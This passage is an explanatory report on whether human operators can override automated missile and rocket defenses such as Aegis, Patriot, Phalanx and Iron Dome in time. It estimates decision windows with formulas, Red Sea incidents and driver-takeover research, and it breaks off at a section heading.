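# Can a human operator take over in time from an automated missile or rocket defense?

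## What these defenses automate and what taking over would mean

Automated air and missile defenses are weapons that detect an incoming missile, rocket, shell or aircraft by radar, work out whether it threatens something worth protecting, and shoot it down. They need little or no human action between the first radar echo and the shot. Armed forces have operated them since around 1980. The best known are Aegis, the radar and missile system on U.S. Navy warships; Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that is a ship's last layer of defense; Patriot, the U.S. Army's mobile missile battery; and Iron Dome, which Israel built against short-range rockets. A land version of Phalanx protects bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a count of at least 89 militaries that use air defenses with automated functions.

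Nearly all of these weapons have an operator at a console whose job includes correcting the machine. It is hard to say whether the operator could do so in time, because armed forces bought the automation to react faster than people can. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying Soviet missiles, and naval planners grew more worried that their defenses reacted too slowly. Phalanx was developed in response. Its crews have to catch the computer's mistakes in whatever time it leaves them out of the few seconds an attack allows.

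The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general form of this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which drew mainly on industrial process control. She observed that designers see the operator as unreliable, automate what they can, and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. Usually the operator must still watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and automation has removed the practice. It also requires more skill than ordinary operation did, because the operator steps in when something unusual has happened. Watching is also hard, because people cannot attend for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Where a computer decides faster than a person can, or from more variables, nobody can check each of its decisions as it makes them.

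John Hawley, in *Patriot Wars* (2017), reached much the same diagnosis from about 35 years of work on Patriot as an engineering psychologist. He does not conclude that armies should give up the automation. He thinks an operator who insists on approving each step could be overwhelmed by a large number of ballistic missiles arriving together, and that trusting the machine too little can do harm, just as trusting it too much can.

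### One engagement, from detection to intercept

An engagement is the sequence of stages that ends with a hit or a miss. The stages look similar in all these systems and are clearest in a missile battery defending a town or an airfield.

When the radar picks up an echo, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and course, to which it later attaches an identity. At this point a person can do little except watch, and the display is already filtered. On Aegis, for example, the crew can activate a rule called Drop-Track, which clears from the display any track that meets preset criteria for a false one, such as weather clutter.

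Next, the computer or a crew member identifies the track as friend, unknown or hostile. The computer can do this from the object's location and speed, its electronic emissions, and its response to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. People contribute the most information the machine lacks at this stage, because they may know of a returning patrol, a flight plan or a warning from another unit.

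The computer then projects the object's path and compares it with the protected area. According to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, an Iron Dome battery has a radar, a battle management center and three or four launchers with up to 20 interceptors each, and it saves interceptors by ignoring rockets headed for open ground. If several threats arrive at once, the software ranks them by preset parameters. The crew makes the legal and tactical judgments by applying the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when it may use force.

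The next step is choosing a weapon. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* describes software that evaluates more than 800 possible intercepts per target within a few seconds, matching interceptor to launcher while respecting no-fire zones and the safety of friendly aircraft. It then displays the highest-ranked plan. The operator can accept that plan, pick another from the list, or direct a particular launcher to fire.

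In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a launch but nothing fires until a person acts, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. The operator can still abort a Patriot missile in flight, though the newest Patriot interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and steers itself from there. With a gun, the operator can cut the burst short but cannot call back rounds already in the air. After the shot, a person or the system has to judge whether it worked, and Phalanx makes that assessment itself.

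To intervene sensibly at any point in this sequence, the operator needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard definition gives it three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what it will do next. At a Patriot console, the first level might be noticing a new track, fast and descending, with no IFF reply. The second is understanding that this fits either an incoming missile or a friendly jet with a dead transponder. The third is predicting where the object will be in twenty seconds and what the battery will do about it before then. The operator therefore has to keep track of both the airspace and the weapon, and may misread one while understanding the other.

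Hawley reports from research on other automated systems that automation reduces this awareness, and that operators with little to do notice abnormal events later and take longer to regain control. An American general who wrote to Hawley's laboratory in 2004 described the working conditions as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley interpreted the panic as the crew trying to rebuild its awareness from nothing.

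### What each system does without consent

*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper from the American advocacy group ARI, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the fielded weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. Those conditions depend on which mode the crew has chosen.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Aegis and Patriot, which offer nearly the same choices. On either system, the crew can identify tracks by hand or let the computer do it. In the semi-automatic mode, which the Navy calls Auto SM after its Standard Missile, the system picks out threatening targets and a person does the firing. In the automatic mode, which the Navy calls Auto-Special, the system engages any track that meets set parameters, and a person can halt it. The Army and Navy use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic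 engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors share the work of identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even while the system runs in an automatic mode.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once Safeguard had the go-ahead, its computer ran the battle. As a result, Patriot's automatic mode is, in Hawley's description, mostly all or nothing, and operators have few ways to influence its decisions without switching it off. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use this mode. That changed in 1991 with Iraq's Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complicated for a person to take part in each step.

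Official statements about Phalanx appear to conflict. The U.S. Navy presents it as the only deployed weapon of its class that can search, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill on its own. But a British defence minister told Parliament in 2014, in an answer that Bode and Watts reprint, that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. Both statements can be true if the American one describes what the gun can do and the British one describes how the Royal Navy uses it. They can also both be true if "authorise" includes switching the gun to automatic, which an operator facing too many missiles can do, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. In that case the operator consents in advance to whatever the gun engages while it is on automatic, which is much weaker than consenting to a particular shot.

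The land-based counter-rocket guns are adapted from Phalanx, according to NAVSEA, the U.S. Navy's engineering command. According to British doctrine quoted by Bode and Watts, Phalanx in automatic mode can destroy incoming rockets within "very limited parameters". *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer, RTX, says the current version has control stations where operators can identify a target through a camera before firing. A crew may not have time to do this.

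Accounts of Iron Dome directly contradict one another. In *Trigger fingers*, an April 2017 Ynetnews interview, Lt. Dima Kisilov describes the night that February when four rockets flew from Sinai towards the Israeli resort of Eilat. He says that the radar shows birds and clouds as well as rockets, that "there's no such thing as auto-pilot", and that an officer has at most 15 seconds to decide. That night he had just enough time to ask a technician, whose screen showed slightly different data, what he was seeing before he decided to intercept. The whole process took 14 seconds. Defense Update also reports that the software requests permission to launch, and an operator told Israel Today that soldiers decide in a flash which rockets to take down.

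Moment's *Inside the Iron Dome* (2018), which focuses on Chanoch Levin, who led the system's development, gives a different account. Operators would have less than 15 seconds to decide how to respond to short-range fire from Gaza, so the developers left the decision entirely to the automated system. Five soldiers would monitor from a trailer, with no time to press a fire button.

Kisilov was describing a launch he had ordered himself, which is good evidence that people have made the launch decision in at least some engagements. Moment was describing what the developers planned for the shortest flights. *The Dome vs. the Qassam*, an article in the trade publication Israel Defense, falls between the two, describing a mostly automatic process in which operators sometimes choose to launch a second interceptor. The simplest explanation is that the battery has both a consent mode and an automatic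 one, as Patriot does, and the crew uses whichever the range allows. That is a guess, however, and each side had some reason to favor its own account, since officers take pride in their judgement and engineers in their machine.

| System | Fires without a human act | Needs a person's consent | What a person can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Yes, under Auto-Special, at tracks that meet set parameters | Every shot under Auto SM | An Auto-Special engagement |
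| Patriot | Yes, in automatic mode | Every launch in semi-automatic mode | An automatic engagement before launch, and a missile in flight |
| Phalanx | Yes, as the U.S. Navy describes it | Every weapons release, according to the British government | The engagement, by human override |
| Counter-rocket guns | Yes, in automatic mode | Unclear; the crew can check a target by camera first | Probably the same as naval Phalanx |
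| Iron Dome | Disputed: yes in Moment, no in Ynetnews | Disputed: every launch in Defense Update and Israel Today | The proposed plan, by choosing another or overriding it |

The override entries for Phalanx and Iron Dome rest partly on a 2020 document from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Bode and Watts cite. The campaign is a coalition that seeks a ban on autonomous weapons, but it accepted that both systems leave an opportunity for an override. Bode and Watts warn that governments keep many technical details secret, that rules of engagement change with the situation, and that a system may have an automatic function that its owners choose not to use. All the entries describe what the systems can do, so the table does not show which setting a crew was using at a particular time.

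### Four acts that all count as taking over

Taking over here means that an operator replaces a decision of the automation with their own. Operators can do this in four different ways, which require different knowledge.

In semi-automatic mode, an operator ordinarily fires by approving an engagement. The operator should first know that the display has identified the track correctly and that the rules of engagement allow the shot, but the system will fire on an approval from someone who knows neither. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. An approval can also involve more than one person. Lt. Ron Shavit fired an Israeli Patriot at a drone from Gaza in 2014, and it would not have launched if he had hesitated. He told Ynetnews that he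 first radioed for permission, as high as the air force commander, and that such a decision takes between 10 and 45 seconds.

With a veto, an operator who hesitates lets the system fire. To stop it, the operator has to know that an engagement is pending, which track it concerns, and that there is some reason to doubt it, but doesn't need to establish what the object is. A wrong veto lets a real missile through, and that missile may be heading for the operator's own position, so an operator who is merely uneasy about a track has a strong motive to let the system proceed. Bode and Watts, following researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, call the veto that remains in automatic mode "time-restricted".

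Reclassifying a track means changing its identity, for instance from hostile to friend. The operator needs positive evidence of what the object is, not just doubt, and that evidence must come from a source other than the computer's own conclusion. Getting it can be slow. Under a 1991 U.S. Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, crews who received no IFF reply were to send as many aircraft as possible to the contact, and to assume it was an enemy if time was short. Reclassification is the most complete correction because it changes the identity on which the later stages depend and lets the automation keep defending against everything else. Halting an engagement may leave the track on the screen still labeled hostile.

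Fully manual engagement would mean that a person chooses the target, aims, and times the shot. Against a fast target this is often physically impossible. Suppose a missile crosses in front of a gun at 300 meters per second and the shells need one second to reach it. The gunner must aim 300 meters ahead of the missile, and a timing error of a tenth of a second makes the burst miss by 30 meters. The timing is even tighter for the fuse of an Iron Dome interceptor. According to Moment, its computer had to recognise within microseconds that it was close enough to the rocket to detonate.

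When crews engage "by hand", they generally pick a target and a launcher, while computers still do the aiming and steering. Crews may have time to do this against a slow drone or a distant aircraft, but they may well have none against a mortar bomb. Because computers do the aiming and steering, an operator whose fire-control computer has failed has little to fall back on, unlike a driver who takes over from a failed automatic car and can still steer it.

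### What sets off a takeover

Sometimes the system signals the operator to act. A semi-automatic weapon does this routinely, by marking a threat on the display and waiting for permission. The operator then knows that a decision is due and which track it concerns. The signal also provides a clear starting point for measuring takeover time, the interval from the signal to the operator's first deliberate control action.

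Other takeovers begin with a planned change of mode. A Phalanx operator who expects more missiles than the crew can handle turns the automation on and must later turn it off. A Patriot crew may switch to automatic when it expects ballistic missiles. Planning gives people time to prepare, but they must then remember which mode the system is in and what their next command will do in that mode. In 2003 a Patriot officer gave an order meant only to ready his launchers, but in automatic mode it amounted to an order to fire.

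The remaining trigger is an error that the system does not report, so the operator has to notice it unaided. Much of the evidence on takeover times comes from cars, but the comparison needs care here. A car with what the industry calls Level 3 automation drives itself and issues a request when the driver needs to take over. Experiments on such cars usually time the driver from that request. A weapon that has classified a friendly aircraft as hostile issues no request, because nothing in its data counts as a fault. The track looks like any other hostile track, and the software goes on to the next stage.

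Cars can also fail without warning. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 that Kahn and colleagues describe, the Autopilot system did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, but no alert warned him about the trailer. He could have seen it through the windscreen if he had looked up. A Patriot operator usually cannot see the aircraft directly. It appears as a symbol on a display, drawn by the same computer that made the mistake, so the first sign of trouble may have to come from elsewhere, such as a radio call or a flight plan that somebody remembers. In 2003, a Patriot system showed its crew a ballistic missile, and the crew shot down a U.S. Navy F-18. Hawley has never believed that the crew knew for certain what it had fired at.

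## Calculating the seconds available

The decision window is the time between a usable track and the last moment at which a person's decision can still change the outcome. For a missile flying straight at the weapon that defends against it, five quantities fix the window:

W = (Rd − Rk)/vt − Rk/vi − ts

Rd is the detection range, the distance at which the radar has a track good enough to act on. It is a little shorter than the range of the first echo, because the radar needs several echoes to work out course and speed. Rk is the range at which the intercept must occur, and vt is the threat's speed, so the first term is the time the threat takes to fly from Rd to Rk. The interceptor covers Rk at an average speed of vi, so it must leave the launcher Rk/vi seconds before the intercept. The last term, ts, is the time the system spends computing, preparing the launcher and getting the interceptor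 out of it. W is the time left for the operator, and if it is negative, even an instant decision comes too late.

Rk cannot be zero, because debris from a destroyed missile keeps flying. In Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, former U.S. Navy captain Carl Schuster gave CNN rough figures for a missile that a ship's gun destroys at close range. He thought about 2% of the debris from a subsonic missile might reach a ship a mile away, compared with up to 70% from a supersonic or ballistic missile. A faster missile therefore leaves the defender less time both because it covers the distance sooner and because the defender has to stop it farther out.

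Many defenders want time for a second shot in case the first one misses. This shortens W, because the first intercept has to happen early enough for someone to see the result, launch again and still hit the threat by Rk. If judging the first shot and releasing the second takes ta seconds, the first intercept must come ta + Rk/vi seconds before the second. The threat is farther away at that point, so the first interceptor also has farther to fly. Together, these effects shorten W by (ta + Rk/vi) × (1 + vt/vi) seconds. Firing two interceptors together avoids this loss of time but uses more ammunition.

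The formula assumes that the operator must consent to firing and can wait until the last useful moment. In automatic mode, the operator can only veto, and the system may fire as soon as it has a firing solution. The operator then has the processing time, ts, plus the interceptor's flight time if the weapon allows an abort in flight, as Patriot does. With a gun, the operator has little more than ts. An operator in automatic mode can therefore have less time than W, even when W is large.

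### A missile just above the waves

Anti-ship cruise missiles often fly a few meters above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar for most of their flight. They remain a threat. The destroyer USS Spruance shot down four of them and twelve drones on its 2026 deployment to the Middle East, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026).

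Simple geometry gives the distance at which such a missile can first appear. From a height h, the line of sight touches the Earth's surface at a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth is a third larger than it is. With distance in kilometers and heights in meters, the radar horizon is then

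d = 4.12 (√h1 + √h2)

where h1 is the height of the antenna and h2 the height of the missile.

If an antenna is 16 meters above the water and a missile flies at 5 meters, the horizon is 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 25.7 kilometers away. The other assumed values are an intercept no closer than 5 kilometers, an average interceptor speed of 800 meters per second, and 8 seconds for the system itself. A missile at 290 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes 71 seconds to fly from the horizon to the 5-kilometer mark. Subtracting 6 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 8 for the system gives a W of about 57 seconds. At 850 meters per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, the missile covers the same distance in 24 seconds, and W is about 10 seconds.

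The fast missile is about three times as fast as the slow one, but it cuts the window by more than a factor of five because the 14 seconds for the interceptor and the system do not shrink when the threat speeds up. On these assumptions, the window falls to zero at a threat speed of about 1,450 meters per second.

Leaving time for a second shot, including 4 seconds to judge the first, cuts the time available from 57 seconds to 43. Against the faster missile, it leaves the crew 11 seconds short, so they get only one attempt, using either one interceptor or two launched together.

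Raising the radar antenna from 16 to 25 meters moves the horizon out by 4 kilometers, which adds 14 seconds against the slow missile and 5 against the fast one. The 25.7-kilometer horizon of the lower antenna is a best case, because radar echoes from waves, called clutter, can delay a usable track. If clutter delays the track until the missile is 20 kilometers away, the window against the fast missile falls from 10 seconds to about 3.

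### Rockets and mortar bombs

An unguided rocket or mortar bomb climbs into the radar's view soon after launch, so the horizon matters much less. What limits the defender is the length of the flight. The window becomes

W = T − tp − tl

where T is the flight time, tp is the time the radar needs to establish a track and predict the impact point, and tl is how long before impact the defender must give the order to fire.

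If we ignore air resistance and treat the rocket as a thrown object, its flight time is T = √(2R tan θ / g), where R is now the distance to the target, θ the launch angle and g the acceleration of gravity. A rocket fired at 45 degrees from 7 kilometers away is in the air for about 38 seconds. If tracking the rocket and predicting its path take 8 seconds, and the interceptor must launch 12 seconds before impact, the operator has 18 seconds. Firing the same distance at 20 degrees requires a launch speed about a quarter higher, but cuts the flight to 23 seconds and the operator's window to 3.

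Mortars fire at steep angles, which gives the defender more time. A bomb launched at 60 degrees from 2 kilometers away stays up for about 27 seconds. If the radar takes 6 seconds and the order to fire must reach the gun 7 seconds before impact, the operator has 14 seconds.

The middle term, tp, is partly a matter of choice. The radar observes the beginning of the rocket's arc and extrapolates the rest, so observing for longer gives a better estimate of where the rocket will land. But each extra second of observation leaves the operator one second less to act.

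Civilian warning times are a public check on these numbers. Israel's Home Front Command, which runs the sirens, gives people in Sderot, a town beside the Gaza Strip, about 15 seconds to reach shelter, and people in Tel Aviv about 90. The simple formula gives a flight time of 29 seconds for a rocket fired at Sderot from 4 kilometers away, and 115 seconds for one fired at Tel Aviv from 65 kilometers. Both warning times look like the flight time minus some seconds for detecting the rocket and sounding the alert.

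The operator has less time than a resident because the interceptor must launch before the rocket lands, so the operator covering Sderot almost certainly has less than 15 seconds. If tl is 12 seconds, as assumed above, about 3 seconds would be left. This makes Moment's account of a fully automatic launch more believable for the shortest flights. It doesn't contradict Lt. Kisilov, whose 14-second decision concerned rockets fired at Eilat from Sinai.

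### What commanders and published ranges indicate

The best public figures for Aegis come from officers who fought the Houthis, the Yemeni militia that began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. In a February 2024 CBS *60 Minutes* broadcast, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper describes a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile flying at about Mach 5, or 3,000 miles an hour, and says the captain of the targeted destroyer has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot. Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason says his ship detects such missiles one to two minutes out and that he also has 9 to 15 seconds to decide.

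Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney gave a slightly wider range of 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time, his crew had to determine whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure nobody was out on deck. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* adds that crews also had to choose the weapon.

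The formula can explain why two minutes' warning leaves only 15 seconds. A missile flying at 3,000 miles an hour is about 80 kilometers away one minute before impact. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a study by a student team at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, lists the speed of the Navy's SM-2 interceptor as about 1,200 meters per second. Assuming again that the system needs 8 seconds, and that the intercept must happen at least 25 kilometers away, a ship that detects the missile one minute before impact has about 12 seconds to decide. With two minutes' warning, it has more than a minute if it fires a single shot, but only about 19 seconds if the captain wants to leave time for a second.

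The match depends partly on the choice of 25 kilometers, so it shows only that the officers' figures are plausible. The officers also gave journalists round numbers, and Cooper and Smith may have been repeating the same briefing. None of the three men said whether the seconds were a limit set by physics or the time crews usually took.

Published ranges and speeds allow a similar estimate for Patriot and for guns. Jones and colleagues give the Patriot radar a detection range of 100 kilometers and the PAC-3, the newer Patriot interceptor, a speed of about 1,390 meters per second. They give the Phalanx gun a maximum range of 5.48 kilometers and a shell speed of about 1,110 meters per second. The table applies the formula to rounded versions of these figures. Every threat speed, intercept range and system time in the table is an assumption, as is the starting range in every row except the first.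 The calculated windows also tend to be too long, because an interceptor's average speed is lower than its top speed.

| Defense and threat | Rd (km) | Rk (km) | vt (m/s) | vi (m/s) | ts (s) | W (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, ballistic missile | 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 1,390 | 8 | 38 |
| Patriot, anti-radiation missile released at 40 km | 40 | 10 | 700 | 1,390 | 8 | 28 |
| Patriot, anti-radiation missile released at 25 km | 25 | 10 | 700 | 1,390 | 8 | 6 |
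| Phalanx, missile just below the speed of sound | 5.5 | 1.6 | 290 | 1,100 | 3 | 9 |
| Phalanx, supersonic missile | 5.5 | 1.6 | 850 | 1,100 | 3 | 0 |
| Vehicle active protection, rocket fired from 100 m | 0.1 | 0.01 | 250 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, so when one approaches a Patriot battery, the crew's decision affects its own survival. Even a very good radar can't track the missile separately until an aircraft releases it, so a pilot who flies 15 kilometers closer before firing leaves the crew 22 fewer seconds to respond.

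The times in the Phalanx rows are based on the assumption that the gun acquires its target only at maximum range. If the ship's main radar handed over a track earlier, the operator's time would begin sooner, and most of it would pass before the missile came within the gun's range.

Active protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy, use small launchers on tanks and other vehicles to destroy anti-tank rockets just before they hit. A rocket fired from 100 meters away arrives in 0.4 seconds, so a person can switch the system on or off but cannot take part in a particular engagement. A guided missile fired from 2 kilometers away takes several seconds to arrive, so the time available depends on how soon the vehicle's radar detects it.

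The fewest public figures are available for the counter-rocket guns. Jones and colleagues considered two Army radars used to locate mortars and rockets, with ranges of 10 and 20 kilometers, but dropped both because they left "well below one minute" to respond to long-range missiles. A mortar bomb is much slower, so the 14 seconds calculated above is probably a better guide to what a gun crew faces.

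### The USS Gravely intercept

On January 30, 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. CNN reported that the missile came as close as a mile. An anonymous senior defense official confirmed that the ship used the gun and said the missile came within a nautical mile, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024).

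Schuster told CNN that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour and was probably about 4 seconds from hitting the ship. Those figures don't quite fit together if the missile was a mile away, because at that speed it would cover a mile in 6 seconds and a nautical mile in about 7. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives a higher speed for such Houthi cruise missiles, around 1,100 kilometers an hour, which reduces those times to about 5 and 6 seconds. Schuster also thought that the gun fired for 2 to 3 seconds. If it opened fire when the missile was a mile away, the missile was 3 to 4 seconds from the ship when the burst ended, which may be what he meant. The missile was probably destroyed between 3 and 7 seconds before it would have hit the ship.

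The crew may have had more time than those seconds. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour that rose over the 25.7-kilometer horizon of the earlier example would have needed about 90 seconds to come within a mile of the ship. During that time the ship could in principle have fired longer-range weapons. Lendon reports that American ships had usually stopped Houthi missiles at eight miles or more. At 600 miles an hour, a missile covers the seven miles between that distance and the Gravely's intercept in 42 seconds.

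Nobody has explained publicly why so little time was left. The defense official declined to say why the Phalanx had to shoot the missile down. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Military Times that a low-flying missile might have come into view only when it was well inside the range of the Standard Missiles. He also thought the ship might have fired its five-inch gun and missed. It was also unclear whether Gravely carried Evolved Sea Sparrow missiles, which reach much farther than the Phalanx. The War Zone, an American defense news site, wrote in *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* that it was unclear how the missile had got through.

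The accounts also leave out whether the gun was on automatic and whether a sailor ordered it to fire. The incident is therefore good evidence of how little time remains at the last layer of defense, but not of whether a person was able to use that time. If the crew had been following the missile since the horizon, somebody could have decided a minute earlier to let the gun fire. If the missile surprised them, the burst took up about half of the remaining time.

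### How a Naval Postgraduate School team divided the time

Jones and colleagues asked how the available minutes divide among the decisions in an engagement. They broke the "kill chain", the military's term for the sequence from finding a target to checking that it is destroyed, into 17 steps. Seven are for finding the object and determining what and where it is, three for tracking it, three for choosing a response, two for firing, and two for judging the result and shooting again if necessary.

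The team set up three scenarios from open-source figures, each with one threat. In the easiest, an early-warning radar detects a Chinese WZ-8 drone 58.65 minutes away, and people make every decision without help. In the hardest, an Aegis radar detects a DF-17, a Chinese hypersonic missile, 1.51 minutes away, and the computer makes every decision. The team divided each total equally among the 17 steps, which gave people 3.45 minutes per decision and the computer 0.09 minutes, or about 5 seconds. The team ran each scenario 1,000 times in simulation, letting the step times vary by up to 10% either way. The people always finished before the drone arrived. The computer finished in time against the DF-17 in 83.5% of runs.

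On paper, automation saved more than 97% of the time. The team based these times on how long the drone and the missile would take to arrive, dividing each arrival time equally among the steps, and did not measure people or computers. The 97% follows from the ratio between the two arrival times. So does the team's finding that a defense against the hardest threat succeeds only when automation saves more than about 97%. The steps for finding and fixing the target had the largest effect on the total mainly because there are seven of them. The team acknowledged that performance data were lacking and recommended collecting real timings for human decisions.

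The Red Sea accounts suggest that a trained crew needs far less than 3.45 minutes per step. Robertson's crew made its whole decision in 9 to 20 seconds, but Aegis handled detection and tracking for it, while the people in the simulation worked unaided.

The middle scenario is more informative because the team used risk to decide how much to automate. The threat was a DF-21D, a Chinese anti-ship ballistic missile, which would arrive in 9.72 minutes. Using a ten-level scale of automation, the team assigned low-risk steps such as collecting data entirely to the computer. The computer would also classify and locate the target, then inform the operator. For checking how close friendly forces were and selecting the attack, it would only offer options for the operator to choose from. For ranking targets, attacking, and attacking again, it would propose an action and the operator would approve it.

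Under this arrangement the defense failed in all 1,000 runs, because the missile always hit before an attack option was selected. The team then raised the level of automation on six steps, including all five in which a person had been choosing or approving, and the defense succeeded every time. On the team's scale, the operator has at most a limited time to veto at the new levels, and at the higher ones only receives a report of what the computer has done.

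The numbers are not very reliable. The team's list of threats gives the DF-21D a range of 12,000 kilometers, several times the usual estimates, and 9.72 minutes matches neither that range nor the detection range it gives for the early-warning radar. The simulation includes network delays and one second for the weapon to react, but it appears to leave out the interceptor's flight time. If the DF-17 flies at the listed 3,430 meters per second, and an interceptor as fast as an SM-2 has to meet it 50 kilometers out, the interceptor must launch 42 seconds before they meet. After allowing 8 seconds for the system, the operator has about 26 of the 91 seconds between detection and impact.

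Still, the overall pattern doesn't depend on those inputs. Keeping people on the riskiest decisions also keeps them on slow steps, and when a crew is short of time, automating those steps would save the most. The simulation could not settle whether a crew should hand them to the computer, because the team fixed the probabilities of detection and of a kill at 100%, which gave the computer no chance of choosing the wrong target.

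### Faster missiles and earlier warning

A faster missile leaves the operator less time unless the radar tracks it from farther away, and the formula gives the range needed to compensate. With the same 5-kilometer intercept, 800-meter-per-second interceptor and 8 seconds of system time as before, keeping 30 seconds for a decision requires a track at 18 kilometers for a missile flying at 290 meters per second. The required range rises to 80 kilometers at 1,700 meters per second (about Mach 5, the usual threshold for "hypersonic") and to about 157 kilometers at Mach 10.

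To track a sea-skimming missile early, a ship needs data from a radar at a higher altitude, because the horizon blocks its own radar, however powerful. From an aircraft at 3,000 meters, the horizon for a missile 5 meters above the water is about 235 kilometers away. If the aircraft's radar can detect the missile at that distance and pass the track to the ship, the time available grows from 57 seconds to about 13 minutes against the slow missile in the earlier example, and from 10 seconds to about 4 minutes against the fast one. The ship's own weapons may still be unable to reach the missile before it crosses the ship's horizon, but the captain can decide long before then. Osborn's *Ocean Warrior Defenses* reports that the commander of an American carrier strike group in the Red Sea in 2024 said fighter jets had proved valuable as airborne sensors for this purpose.

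High-flying threats give more warning, though less than a radar's listed range suggests. The DF-17, for example, releases a glider that spends much of its flight far lower than an ordinary ballistic missile would. At an assumed height of 40 kilometers, the glider stays below the horizon of a surface radar until it is about 840 kilometers away, which leaves 4 minutes at Mach 10. Judged only by its listed range of 4,828 kilometers, the early-warning radar in the Postgraduate School study would increase the warning from a minute and a half to 12 minutes against a DF-17 launched from its full 2,500 kilometers.

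Flying low helps cruise missiles in the same way over land. Siegel (2026) notes in *Layered Missile Defenses Intercept IRGC Ballistic Missile Attack on U.S. Forces* that cruise missiles hug the terrain, which gives radar less time to detect them, whereas ballistic missiles follow predictable arcs.

A crew can get some warning before a missile launches. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told *60 Minutes* that a cruise or ballistic missile launch would follow 5 or 10 minutes after his strike group detected a Houthi surveillance drone. His staff concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to aim. A crew that recognizes this pattern gains minutes to wake the captain, clear the deck and choose a mode, but the time to respond to the missile itself does not change.

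## How long drivers need to regain control of an automated car

The Postgraduate School team did not time any people, and the Red Sea officers gave only round numbers. Research on automated cars provides better measurements of how long people need to take over from a machine. In a driving simulator, researchers can safely give dozens of people the same warning on the same stretch of road, record their eyes, hands and feet to a fraction of a second, and repeat the drive with less warning. Lu, Happee and de Winter note in *Take over!* (2020) that researchers had by then run well over a hundred such simulator studies, and far fewer on roads and test tracks.

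Most of these studies concern Level 3 cars, whose drivers may read or watch a film until they get a takeover request, usually a beep and a message on the dashboard. The time budget, the car's equivalent of the decision window, is the number of seconds between the request and the point where the automation can no longer cope. Under the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping on motorways, a driver has 10 seconds to respond before the car brings itself to a stop, according to the British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025).

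### What counts as regaining control

A driver who hears the request to take over regains control in stages. The driver looks up from the film, puts their hands back on the wheel, and then makes a first deliberate steering or braking movement. Meanwhile, the driver starts working out what the traffic is doing, and continues after that first movement. The driver needs longer still to drive as steadily as someone who had been driving all along. Published "takeover times" differ partly because researchers stop timing at different stages.

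An international standard measures takeover time up to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some use the moment when a hand touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues use the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pushes the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. They chose this definition because earlier experiments had found that people get ready to steer about equally fast in every situation, probably by reflex. However, measuring steering input does not show whether the driver understands why steering is needed.

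| What the driver has achieved | Seconds needed | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the other task | 0.5 | Average in one simulator experiment |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 | Average in one simulator experiment |
| First deliberate steering or braking | 2.7 | Average across many studies |
| A look at the mirrors | About 3 | Average in one simulator experiment |
| Knowing how many cars are nearby and where | 7 to 12 | Video clips |
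| Spotting hidden hazards as well as someone who never stopped driving | 8 | Simulator, eye movements |
| Judging which cars are faster or slower | 20 or more | Video clips |
| Steady control of the car | Up to 20 or 40 | Simulator |

The times for eyes, hands and mirrors come from an experiment by Gold and colleagues in 2013, which Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) summarize in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*

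### The first deliberate input

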